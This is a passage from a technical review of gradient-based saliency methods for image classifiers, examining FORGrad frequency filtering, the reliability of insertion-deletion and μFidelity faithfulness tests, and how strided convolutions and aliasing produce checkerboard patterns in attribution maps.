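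A short row of numbers shows the effect. In an earlier example, a layer with a stride of 2 turned the smooth gradient 4, 3, 2, 1 into 4, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0. Keeping only the constant part and the slowest wave gives

$$1.75,\ 1.96,\ 1.75,\ 1.25,\ 0.75,\ 0.54,\ 0.75,\ 1.25$$

Filtering removes the alternation and keeps the large values on the left. But the largest value is now at the second position, which the layer does not read. The values also rise again at the right end because the Fourier transform treats the row as a loop, so filtering spreads some of the left end's large values there. The filtered gradient is a reasonable guide to important regions but is less reliable for single pixels.

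To choose the cut-off, Muzellec and colleagues tried values from 224, which removes nothing, down to 0. For each network and attribution method, they computed the mean insertion-deletion score (ID) over a set $\mathcal{V}$ of 1,280 images from the ImageNet validation set and kept the best cut-off:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{ID}\big(\varphi_\sigma(x)\big)$$

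where $\varphi_\sigma(x)$ is the attribution map computed with the filtered gradient. They then reported scores on 1,280 other images, so the cut-off was not fitted to the test images. If no filter helps, the search returns 224 and the map stays as it was.

For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10. This leaves almost no detail in the gradient smaller than about 11 pixels, which is half the length of one cycle when 10 cycles span a 224-pixel image. The filter keeps 441 of the 50,176 frequency components, less than 1%. At a cut-off of 5, the maps were too diffuse to interpret.

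### Scores on ResNet50 in 2024

The table gives the main ResNet50 results. SquareGrad averages the squares of the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The times are for 100 images on an Nvidia T4 graphics card and include filtering where it is used.

| Method | Insertion-deletion score | With FORGrad | μFidelity | With FORGrad | Seconds |
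|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 48.3 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 40.6 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 40.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – | 0.39 | – | 368 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | – | 626 |

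(For occlusion, an appendix to the paper gives 0.17 instead of 0.20.)

The filter adds almost no running time. Some methods ran slightly faster with it, so the difference is within the variation between runs. Unfiltered saliency took 0.78 seconds, and filtered saliency is about 700 times as fast as RISE.

RISE scores 0.23 higher than unfiltered saliency, and the filter closes 0.10 of that gap. The search had already picked the best cut-off, so more than half of the gap must come from something that this kind of filter cannot remove. Even if pooling produced all the noise that the filter removes, that noise would not be the main reason for saliency's low score. SmoothGrad fits the pooling explanation better, because the filter closes 0.14 of its 0.18 gap.

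VarGrad and SquareGrad start from the same noisy gradients and score 0.36 without a filter, which is hard to explain if high frequencies are harmful in themselves. Squaring removes the sign, so strong positive and negative gradients add up instead of cancelling. This suggests that the size of the fast fluctuations contains useful information even where their sign does not.

Muzellec and colleagues also applied the filter to the finished attribution map instead of the gradient. For saliency, both versions scored 0.28. Filtering the gradient cancels out clusters of strong positive and negative values, but filtering the finished map treats those clusters as important because the absolute value has already been taken. If the fluctuations were only noise, counting their size should have lowered the score, so this result also suggests that they are not only noise. For most of the other methods,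 filtering the gradient worked better. SmoothGrad scored 0.37 with a filtered gradient and 0.32 with a filtered map, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.31 and 0.26.

### μFidelity and weight randomisation

μFidelity hardly moved. For random sets $S$ of pixels set to a baseline value, the measure is

$$\mu F = \underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i(x),\ f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right)$$

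Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small changes to μFidelity's bias towards high frequencies, described earlier, with random maps of scattered pixels scoring 0.31 and random smooth maps 0.14. This explanation is plausible, but it also makes μFidelity hard to trust. The scattered maps contain no information about the network, yet they scored nearly as high as RISE (0.34), the best method on the other measure.

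They also measured how much a map changes when noise is added to the image. Filtering reduced this change for saliency from 0.67 to 0.53 and slightly increased it for Integrated Gradients, from 0.72 to 0.76. When they combined this measure with the other two into one ranking, gradient-based methods that use the full backward pass took four of the top five places on ResNet50. These methods also held four of the top five places before filtering, so the combined ranking provides little evidence about the filter's effect.

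Finally, they repeated a check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same, it cannot explain what the network has learned. Adding FORGrad didn't change which methods passed, so the filter doesn't remove a map's dependence on the weights. The check cannot show whether the filtered map is more accurate than the original, since an inaccurate map can also change with the weights.

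### The cut-off and the frequencies of pooling

FORGrad removes high frequencies from every source, so its success is only indirect evidence against pooling. The cut-off gives some indication of the sources. A layer that skips every second position on a map $W$ positions wide leaves a pattern with $W/2$ cycles. The five steps that shrink the maps of ResNet50V2 start from widths of 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, so their regular patterns begin at 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles per image. A cut-off of 10 removes the first four patterns and leaves only the lowest frequencies of the fifth. It also removes everything else above 10 cycles, including any real detail and any noise from ReLUs.

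Muzellec and colleagues found that the best cut-off differed between attribution methods on the same network. The best cut-off for the insertion-deletion score was also often not the best for μFidelity, although some filtering could raise μFidelity too. A cut-off that marked where pooling noise begins should depend on the network, not on how the gradient is used afterwards, so the search instead finds the amount of smoothing that suits a particular method and measure. Removing only the checkerboard frequencies would test the effect of striding more directly, but it would miss much of the irregular scatter from real max pooling.

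### The 2026 re-test

Møller and colleagues tested FORGrad on three methods, using 1,000 images. One of the three was Grad-SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that samples random points between the image and several baseline images. They found much smaller gains:

| Method | Without FORGrad | With FORGrad | Separate ResNet50 result, without FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.396 |
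| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.397 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.389 |

Their table of FORGrad results is labelled ResNet50, but its unfiltered scores are averages over the four networks in the study (ResNet50, VGG16, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer). The detailed results for ResNet50 are the higher numbers in the last column. For Ra-NEM, their own method, the same table gives the ResNet50 score of 0.607 rather than the average of 0.494.

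The filtered scores could be averages over the four networks or scores for ResNet50 alone. If they are averages, the filter raised saliency by 0.014 and the other two methods by 0.033 and 0.011. The gains on ResNet50 could still be larger than these averages. For example, if the filter changed nothing on the other three networks, saliency's gain on ResNet50 would be 0.056, about half of the gain in 2024. If the filtered scores are for ResNet50 alone, the filter lowered saliency from 0.396 to 0.308 and Grad-SHAP from 0.389 to 0.354, and raised only Integrated Gradients, by 0.010. The scores seem more likely to be averages, because Møller and colleagues describe the filter as an improvement. Either way, the re-test does not give a reliable gain for ResNet50.

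The unfiltered scores also differ widely from those of 2024. On ResNet50, saliency scored 0.18 in the earlier paper and 0.396 here, while RISE scored 0.41 and 0.568. Saliency's score changed twice as much between the two test settings as it did with the filter. Møller and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, whereas Muzellec and colleagues start from zeros, and the trained weights may also differ.

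### Gains in insertion, almost none in deletion

The insertion-deletion score combines two tests, and nearly all of FORGrad's gain comes from insertion. Muzellec and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare the scores before and after filtering. A Bayes factor measures how strongly data support one hypothesis over another. On their scale, values above 5 are substantial evidence and values above 10 are strong evidence. The factor was 11.33 for a change in insertion but only 1.79 for a change in deletion.

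They report the two halves separately for a second run on ResNet50, in which they replaced the removed pixels with random noise. A lower deletion score is better.

| Method | Deletion | With FORGrad | Insertion | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
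| VarGrad | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| SquareGrad | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 0.07 | – | 0.41 | – |

Only Integrated Gradients improved on deletion, by 0.01, and that was its whole gain. Four of the six methods got slightly worse.

The gap that FORGrad was meant to close also lies mostly in insertion. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, scored several methods on 3,000 images per network, with zeros for the missing pixels:

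| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |

On ResNet50, saliency and RISE have the same deletion score. On VGG16, whose five pooling layers all use max pooling, all three gradient-based methods beat RISE on deletion. The claim that gradient-based maps are less faithful in networks with max pooling therefore holds for insertion, but not for deletion in these results. A theory of the gap must explain why noisy maps do badly when pixels are added but not when they are removed.

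### Do the tests favour smooth maps?

One possible explanation is the arrangement of the pixels. Suppose an object consists of four pixels in a row, a, b, c and d, and a network's output is the fraction of the three neighbouring pairs that are fully visible. One map ranks the pixels from left to right, and another ranks the same four in a scattered order, as a speckled map would.

| Order | Output during insertion | Mean | Output during deletion | Mean |
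|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| a, c, b, d | 0, 0, 0.67, 1 | 0.42 | 0.67, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

The left-to-right order does better on insertion because it builds up a connected piece of the object, while the jumping order does better on deletion because it breaks up the object sooner. In this example the two effects cancel, and both maps have an insertion-deletion score of 0.25. They may not cancel in a real network, where a few scattered holes could change the output a lot, whichever pixels they cover.

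Muzellec and colleagues tested for such a bias with random maps. Their smooth maps each had one soft blob at a random position, and their high-frequency maps had the same pixel values scattered over the image. They scored 1,000 maps of each kind:

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion-deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |
| Random, low frequency | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
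| Random, high frequency | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |

They concluded that the insertion-deletion score has no apparent bias and that FORGrad's improvement is real. The control does rule out the simplest objection, that any smooth map scores well, because smooth random maps scored, if anything, slightly worse than scattered ones.

As in the four-pixel example, scattered maps do better on deletion and smooth maps do slightly better on insertion. Knowing the right pixels improves deletion only a little, since saliency scored 0.127 and randomly scattered pixels scored 0.138. This counts in FORGrad's favour, because a smooth map loses the advantage of scattering. Filtered saliency lost only 0.01 on deletion in the run with noise, so it was probably better than unfiltered saliency at finding important regions.

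The control doesn't test the effect of smoothing a map that is already roughly right. A random blob usually misses the object or covers the wrong part of it, so it gains little from being connected. Saliency tends to be strong on the object, and joining its speckles into a patch could raise the insertion score even if the speckles accurately showed what the network uses. Shuffling the pixels of a RISE map within small blocks could test this, because it would add high frequencies but keep the importance of each region. If the score fell by about 0.1, smoothness alone could account for gains as large as FORGrad's.

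Muzellec and colleagues suggest that perturbation-based methods may score well because they work much like the tests. Occlusion, for example, covers parts of the image, as deletion does. Gradients lack this advantage, so the researchers find it encouraging that filtered gradients can compete. But occlusion scores only 0.20, so resembling the test did not help it much, and FORGrad is itself tuned on the test. The researchers accept that the choice of measure is an open question and that new measures could change their results.

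Mehrpanah and colleagues object more generally that smoothing can make a map describe a smoother substitute for the network instead of the network itself.

### Replacement pixels

The second run with FORGrad also shows how much the scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. With noise instead of zeros, filtered SmoothGrad fell from 0.37 to 0.21, filtered Integrated Gradients from 0.31 to 0.07, and RISE from 0.41 to 0.34. The gap between filtered SmoothGrad and RISE grew from 0.04 to 0.13, so the finding that filtered gradients come close to RISE depends partly on using zeros.

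Møller and colleagues found the same ranking on ConvNeXt with noise as with zeros and blur. Ra-NEM again came first, and RISE led Integrated Gradients by 0.128 with noise. The team took this as a sign that rankings are stable, but three methods on one network are limited evidence, and a larger study contradicts the conclusion.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 replacement rules on ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods. The rules included constant colours, added noise, shuffled pixels, and images that keep only part of their frequency spectrum. The methods' deletion ranking changed a great deal from rule to rule. Thomas Fel co-wrote both this study and the FORGrad paper.

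They show that this problem exists even for a linear model, whose output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so a good ranking has to take the pixel's value into account. They prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are all optimal under this test. Adding random noise to the pixel in the same model changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, whatever the pixel's value. They prove that saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal under this second test.

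The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not consider this a good sign. At each step, they compared the network's internal response to the altered image with its responses to training images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. They argue that insertion favours whichever method makes the image look normal again in the fewest steps. A smooth map adds whole patches first, which may well give it an advantage on insertion, the metric where FORGrad makes its gains.

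No replacement rule avoids the problem entirely. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that black patches look unnatural, and that blur keeps the slow variations in an image but still produces an unfamiliar picture. Picard and colleagues found that the existing rules that remove information best also produce the strangest images. Even when the replacement covered the whole image, the network usually predicted some class with confidence. They propose constructing, for each network, an image that brings the activations before its last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise, but the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best such image.

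Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score should cancel some of these effects. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed such a measure to make rankings consistent across replacement rules. Picard and colleagues tested it on more methods and rules and found that it only partly solved the problem.

### Comparing the tests with a known answer

An unstable ranking does not by itself show that a test is wrong. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) makes this point about deletion, where a gradient map can score badly because the network saturates, features interact, or masking creates artifacts. Showing that the test has failed requires knowing the right answer independently. The tests are popular because they don't require a known right answer, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers their main advantage.

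The colour counter in *AttributionLab* is hand-built, so we know which pixels it uses. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they recovered those pixels, then correlated this ranking with the ranking from each test. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They did this for two networks, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them erratically.

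| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the erratic network, which is meant to resemble a trained one, the insertion ranking had practically no relation to the true ranking. The deletion ranking was closer to it. This agrees with what Picard and colleagues found on ResNet50 using a different method, and it weakens the evidence for FORGrad, whose gains are mostly in insertion.

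Sensitivity-n did best. This test measures the correlation between the summed attribution of random sets of pixels and the resulting change in output, so it closely resembles μFidelity, on which FORGrad made almost no difference. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the hand-built network counts pixels, so their effects add up, and a correlation of sums suits that case best. In a trained network the effects interact, and the odd results for random maps show that μFidelity has other problems there.

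### Methods that optimise the score directly

FORGrad uses the faithfulness score to tune a single number, while newer methods use it to tune the whole map. Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce maps with high insertion and deletion scores, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains directly on these two tests. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 64 regions and search for the order in which adding them raises the output fastest. Their best version reached an insertion score of 0.848 on images that ResNet-101 classifies correctly. They argue that such tests are the right way to measure faithfulness because they involve changing the image and observing the result, whereas a heatmap that looks plausible is not thereby shown to be faithful.

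Zhang and McMillan built a method that adjusts a mask for each image to maximise insertion, with no other constraint. On ResNet50 its insertion score was 0.849, far above RISE's 0.480, but its deletion score of 0.207 was the worst of all the methods they compared. The maps were fragmented and noisy. Given a completely black image, the method still produced the requested class in 97.1% of cases, so the pattern of the mask alone was enough to produce the prediction.

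For each image, they also found the channels (the separate feature maps in a layer) that supported the original prediction, switched them off, and measured insertion again. On ResNet50, RISE kept 38% of its score, while the unconstrained method kept 82%, so the unconstrained method's high score had come mostly from features that the network had not relied on for the original image.

The highest insertion scores went to fragmented maps, which weakens the suspicion that insertion simply measures smoothness. These results also show that a higher insertion score does not by itself establish a better explanation. FORGrad has far less room to raise its score by fitting maps to the test, because it uses the same cut-off for every image and cannot tailor a pattern to each one. Switching off the supporting channels would still be a useful check on its maps. If the filter merely helps the network recognise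 the object from larger patches, filtered saliency should depend on those channels about as much as RISE does, and it would be easier to accept the higher insertion score as a gain in faithfulness.

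## Strided convolutions and saliency in hidden layers

FORGrad removes high frequencies from the gradient regardless of their source. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) target only one source, convolutions with a stride of 2. They change how these layers pass gradients back and measure whether the maps become more faithful. They don't tune the change on the faithfulness score, so their experiment tests one part of the pooling explanation more directly than FORGrad does. The maps became smoother, but their insertion scores barely rose and their deletion scores got worse.

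Herdt and colleagues stop the backward pass at a chosen feature map in a hidden layer instead of continuing to the image. The attributions there form a coarse map, which they enlarge to the size of the image. This assumes that each position in the hidden layer responds mainly to the same place in the image. They chose hidden layers because maps computed at the image tend to be noisy and maps from the last convolutional layer lack detail.

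Max pooling cannot have caused the strong checkerboard pattern that Herdt and colleagues saw in the hidden layers of ResNet34. The only max pooling layer in a standard ResNet comes before the first block, so a backward pass that stops in a later layer never reaches it.

### The gradient of a strided ResNet block

A ResNet block that halves the width of a map usually has a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 in its shortcut. This convolution passes a gradient to only a quarter of the map's positions, as in the 4×4 example.

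Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) showed this effect on images in an earlier experiment, described in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*. They reconstructed images from hidden activations by repeatedly adjusting an image along the gradient. Reconstructions from an untrained ResNet34 were noisy. They compared these with reconstructions from an untrained ResNet34 that used bilinear downsampling, which computes each new value as a weighted average of neighbouring ones.

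They also reconstructed animal photographs from an early layer of a trained ResNet50 and used a second network to measure how similar the results were to the originals. With ResNet34 as the second network, the gradient method scored higher than an image generator (0.974 against 0.954). With VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16, the generator scored higher (0.801 against 0.722). The noise may therefore contain something that other ResNets respond to and VGG19 does not, although these networks differ in more than how they shrink their maps.

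In ResNet34, as in ResNet50V2, the strided 3×3 convolution on the main path fills in the missing positions, but unevenly. The table shows the sum of the gradients from the two paths for a one-channel block, assuming all nine weights of the 3×3 convolution are 1 and every output receives a gradient of 1.

| Weight of the shortcut | Gradient at the shortcut's positions | At horizontal and vertical neighbours | At diagonal neighbours | Power outside the constant part |
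|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 31% |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 33% |

A moderate positive weight on the shortcut makes the gradient more even, while a large or negative one makes it less even. No shortcut weight can remove the pattern here, because the shortcut changes the gradient at only one of the four positions in each 2×2 square. Trained 3×3 weights could balance the rest, but ordinary training doesn't reward this.

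The gradient pattern also depends on the version of ResNet50. PyTorch's standard version has the stride in the 3×3 convolution, as in the example. The original design puts it in a 1×1 convolution at the start of the main path, so both paths skip the same three quarters of the map and those positions get no gradient.

### Three ways to remove the grid

Herdt and colleagues tried three changes to the strided convolutions. None of them changes the network's first convolution, because the backward pass stops before reaching it.

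The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two 3×3 convolutions of stride 1 and a bilinear downsampling step between them. Each replacement was trained for 10 epochs to reproduce the original layer's output, with the rest of the network frozen. Bilinear downsampling uses all positions about equally, so its gradient has no grid pattern.

The backward hook changes only the gradient, not the network. At each strided convolution, it makes four copies of the outgoing gradient, shifts three of them by one position (right, down, or both), and averages all four. Values pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The table shows this for a 1×1 convolution with a weight of 1 and incoming gradients of 4, 8, 12 and 16.

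| Row | Unshifted | Right | Down | Down and right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 8 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 12, 0, 16, 0 | 0, 12, 0, 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12, 0, 16, 0 | 0, 12, 0, 16 | 3, 3, 4, 4 |

The result is the gradient that 2×2 average pooling would give. The total is still 40, but the map no longer shows that the layer ignores twelve of the sixteen positions.

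The averaging also removes patterns that come from the weights. Herdt and colleagues give the example of a 2×2 convolution with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Its windows do not overlap, yet a quarter of the positions get a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1. After averaging, every position gets 0.5. This is smoother but hides that raising a quarter of the inputs lowers the output.

The forward hook runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. Because a convolution is linear, this is the same as averaging the input first:

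$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} \mathrm{conv}\big(\mathrm{shift}_s(x)\big) = \mathrm{conv}\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} \mathrm{shift}_s(x)\Big)$$

For the same incoming gradient, the layer then returns the same kind of averaged gradient as the backward hook, but with the copies shifted in the opposite direction. The later layers now receive blurred input, which can also change their gradients. Herdt and colleagues included this version to measure how much the change affects predictions. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The robust ResNet50 was trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it.

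| Network | Original | Bilinear surrogate | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29 | 73.12 | 53.25 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 76.05 | 73.00 |
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.89 | 57.86 | 56.10 |

The surrogate is almost as accurate as the original network, while the forward hook lowers ResNet34's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The backward hook does not change predictions. The surrogate's internal computations can still differ from the original's, so its maps strictly explain only the surrogate.

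### Smoother maps with similar scores

Besides the three ImageNet networks, Herdt and colleagues used a ResNet18 that detects tumours in Camelyon16, a set of lymph-node scans from breast cancer patients. They scored maps on 500 images per dataset. They also studied a network that outlines tumours in their own pathology scans, but report no insertion or deletion scores for it. In one of these scans, the map computed at the input image showed mostly edges and noise, while the map at the last convolutional layer marked the whole tumour. With the surrogate, the map at an early hidden layer highlighted individual cell nuclei.

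The next table gives the best scores on two of the ImageNet networks. DeepLift passes back the differences between an image's activations and those of a baseline image, instead of derivatives. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For every method except Grad-CAM, the score is the best over all layers and all versions of the network.

| Network | Test | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
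|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Insertion | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.559 | 0.648 |
| ResNet34 | Deletion | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | Insertion | 0.706 | 0.683 | 0.531 | 0.684 |
| ResNet50 | Deletion | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0.147 |

Across the four networks and both tests, a hidden layer gave the best score in six of eight cases. The input layer gave the best insertion score for the robust ResNet50, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.544 and Grad-CAM 0.397. On Camelyon16, Integrated Gradients in an early hidden layer reached an insertion score of 0.775, compared with 0.625 for Grad-CAM.

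These comparisons favour hidden layers, because the other methods' scores are the best from many layers, while Grad-CAM had only one. The best insertion and deletion scores also come from different layers, so subtracting them does not give the insertion-deletion score of any single map. For ResNet50, DeepLift scored best on insertion in the third group of blocks with the surrogate, and best on deletion in the first group without it. Even with its best layer and fix, the plain gradient scored well below Grad-CAM on insertion.

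The averages over layers are more useful for judging the fixes. The table compares DeepLift maps from hidden layers with those of the original networks. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, so a lower figure means a smoother map. Total variation is reported for the ImageNet and Camelyon16 networks, but the scores are reported only for the ImageNet networks. An increase in the deletion score is a worse result.

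| Change | Total variation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear surrogate | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward hook | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The smoother the maps, the worse they scored on both tests. The forward hook's poor result may be partly due to the damage it does to the network. Such damage cannot explain the backward hook's poor result, because that hook leaves the network and its predictions unchanged.

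The loss on deletion looks larger than it is when given as a percentage, because deletion scores are small. For a map with an insertion score of 0.65 and a deletion score of 0.06, the backward hook would lower the insertion-deletion score by about 0.004, and the surrogate would raise it by about 0.007. Both changes are much smaller than the 0.10 that FORGrad added to saliency on ResNet50, although that gain was for a different method, computed at the input image.

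Herdt and colleagues suggest that deletion scores got worse because strided convolutions make some pixels count more than others. The original network may then rely on fewer pixels, while the surrogate uses pixels more evenly. If so, the checkerboard contains correct information about the original network, which the backward hook removes. Alternatively, a checkerboard might improve deletion scores just by spreading out the deleted regions, as scattering alone did for random maps in the FORGrad study.

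They also repeated the weight-randomisation check on ResNet34, and the scores generally got worse. On the deletion metric, however, maps from the fully randomised network still did slightly better than random noise, so some of that score comes from the architecture.

Herdt and colleagues report input-layer scores only for the original networks, so they don't measure how the fixes affect saliency at the image, where people usually compute it. In their ResNet34 examples, the DeepLift maps at the image looked smooth with or without the fixes, even though the original network's hidden layers had a strong grid. The grid may therefore weaken as attributions pass back through the earlier layers.

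### Aliasing in the forward pass

Skipping positions also causes aliasing in the forward pass. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it gets 1, 1, 1. If the row starts one position later, it gets 0, 0, 0. Either way, later layers receive the same values as they would from a constant row. According to the sampling theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal to avoid this. The usual remedy is to smooth the signal before skipping positions. In this example, averaging neighbouring pairs first gives ½ everywhere, wherever the row starts.

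The missing smoothing step explains both problems. If $B$ smooths a map and $D$ keeps every second position, the forward pass computes $y = DBx$, and the backward pass turns the incoming gradient $g$ into

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = B^T D^T g$$

$D^T$ creates the grid by putting zeros between the values of $g$, and $B^T$ then smooths it away. Without $B$, the forward pass turns high frequencies into low ones, and the backward pass copies low frequencies to high ones.

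A convolution with a large enough window can learn to do some of this smoothing itself. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) points out that the large filters in a network's first layer can do this, but the 1×1 filters in the shortcuts cannot. The backward pass shows the same difference. With equal weights and a uniform incoming gradient, a 7×7 convolution with a stride of 2 leaves 4% of the gradient's power outside the constant component, while a 1×1 convolution with the same stride leaves 75%.

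*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) added a small blur before the skipping step and trained the networks with it. ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, and its predictions changed less often when the image moved slightly. Zhang notes that simply inserting a blur into a network usually makes it worse. The forward hook does this with a 2×2 blur, which probably explains its loss of accuracy.

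In *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) trained networks with nearly the same 2×2 averaging step before each strided convolution. In a small network, the checkerboard disappeared from the gradient of the layer they examined. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.2% to 86.2%.

A small blur reduces aliasing but does not remove it, so *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) applies a Fourier transform to the feature map, keeps only the frequencies that fit on the smaller map, and transforms the result back. This sharp cut can leave ripples around edges, so *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) makes it gradual. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the 2023 paper reports average aliasing of 0.26 for max pooling, 0.17 for striding and zero for both Fourier methods.

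These methods were meant to make networks more robust, and their main results concern adversarial attacks. After a fast form of adversarial training, an ordinary ResNet-18 withstood a stronger attack on 0.16% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 38.41% with the 2022 method.

### Explanations from alias-free networks

According to the formula for the backward pass, alias-free networks should have smoother gradients. No published study appears to have tested whether this makes ordinary input gradients more faithful, though two recent studies come close. Møller and colleagues still described pooling in 2026 as the likely reason for poor gradient attributions in convolutional networks.

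*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) replaced strided convolutions with alias-free downsampling in B-cos networks. For each image, a B-cos network acts as a weighted sum of the pixels, and its explanation shows how much each pixel contributes. The standard version's explanations had severe grid patterns. These patterns accurately reflect the weights the network applies, so removing them meant changing the network.

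The grids disappeared from the new explanations. Arya and colleagues compared these explanations with boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of pneumonia. On ResNet50, the average overlap with the boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive attribution inside them fell from 24.1% to 20–21%. On ConvNeXt, both measures improved slightly. However, these results provide little evidence about faithfulness, because an explanation can match a radiologist's box without matching what the network uses.

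Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured faithfulness in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, with and without a block that smooths the feature maps after an early layer. Their measure, ROAD, removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast accuracy falls. A higher score is better.

| Dataset | Saliency | With smoothing | Integrated Gradients | With smoothing |
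|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Saliency improved on all three datasets, most clearly on ImageNette, but Integrated Gradients stayed the same or got worse. This is weak support for the idea that smoother networks have more faithful gradients. It is even weaker evidence about aliasing, because the block smooths feature maps without shrinking them and also lets an unsmoothed copy through. When 65 graduate students compared saliency maps from an ordinary network and the two robust ones, 58% found the smoothed version the easiest to understand.

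### The maximum and the skipping step

Zhang's way of adding the blur to max pooling separates the two possible causes of noise, which are taking the maximum and skipping results. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is the same as taking the maximum of every possible window and then keeping every second result. Zhang puts the blur between these steps, so it smooths the results before any are skipped and doesn't change how the maximum is taken.

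The next table shows how much this helps, measured by the share of the gradient's power outside the constant part when every output receives a gradient of 1. The max pooling figures are for a feature map of independent random values, as in the earlier comparison of strides.

| Layer | No smoothing | 2×2 average before skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution, stride 2 | 75% | 0% |
| 3×3 convolution with equal weights, stride 2 | 19% | 0% |
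| 2×2 max pooling, stride 2 | 75% | 66% |

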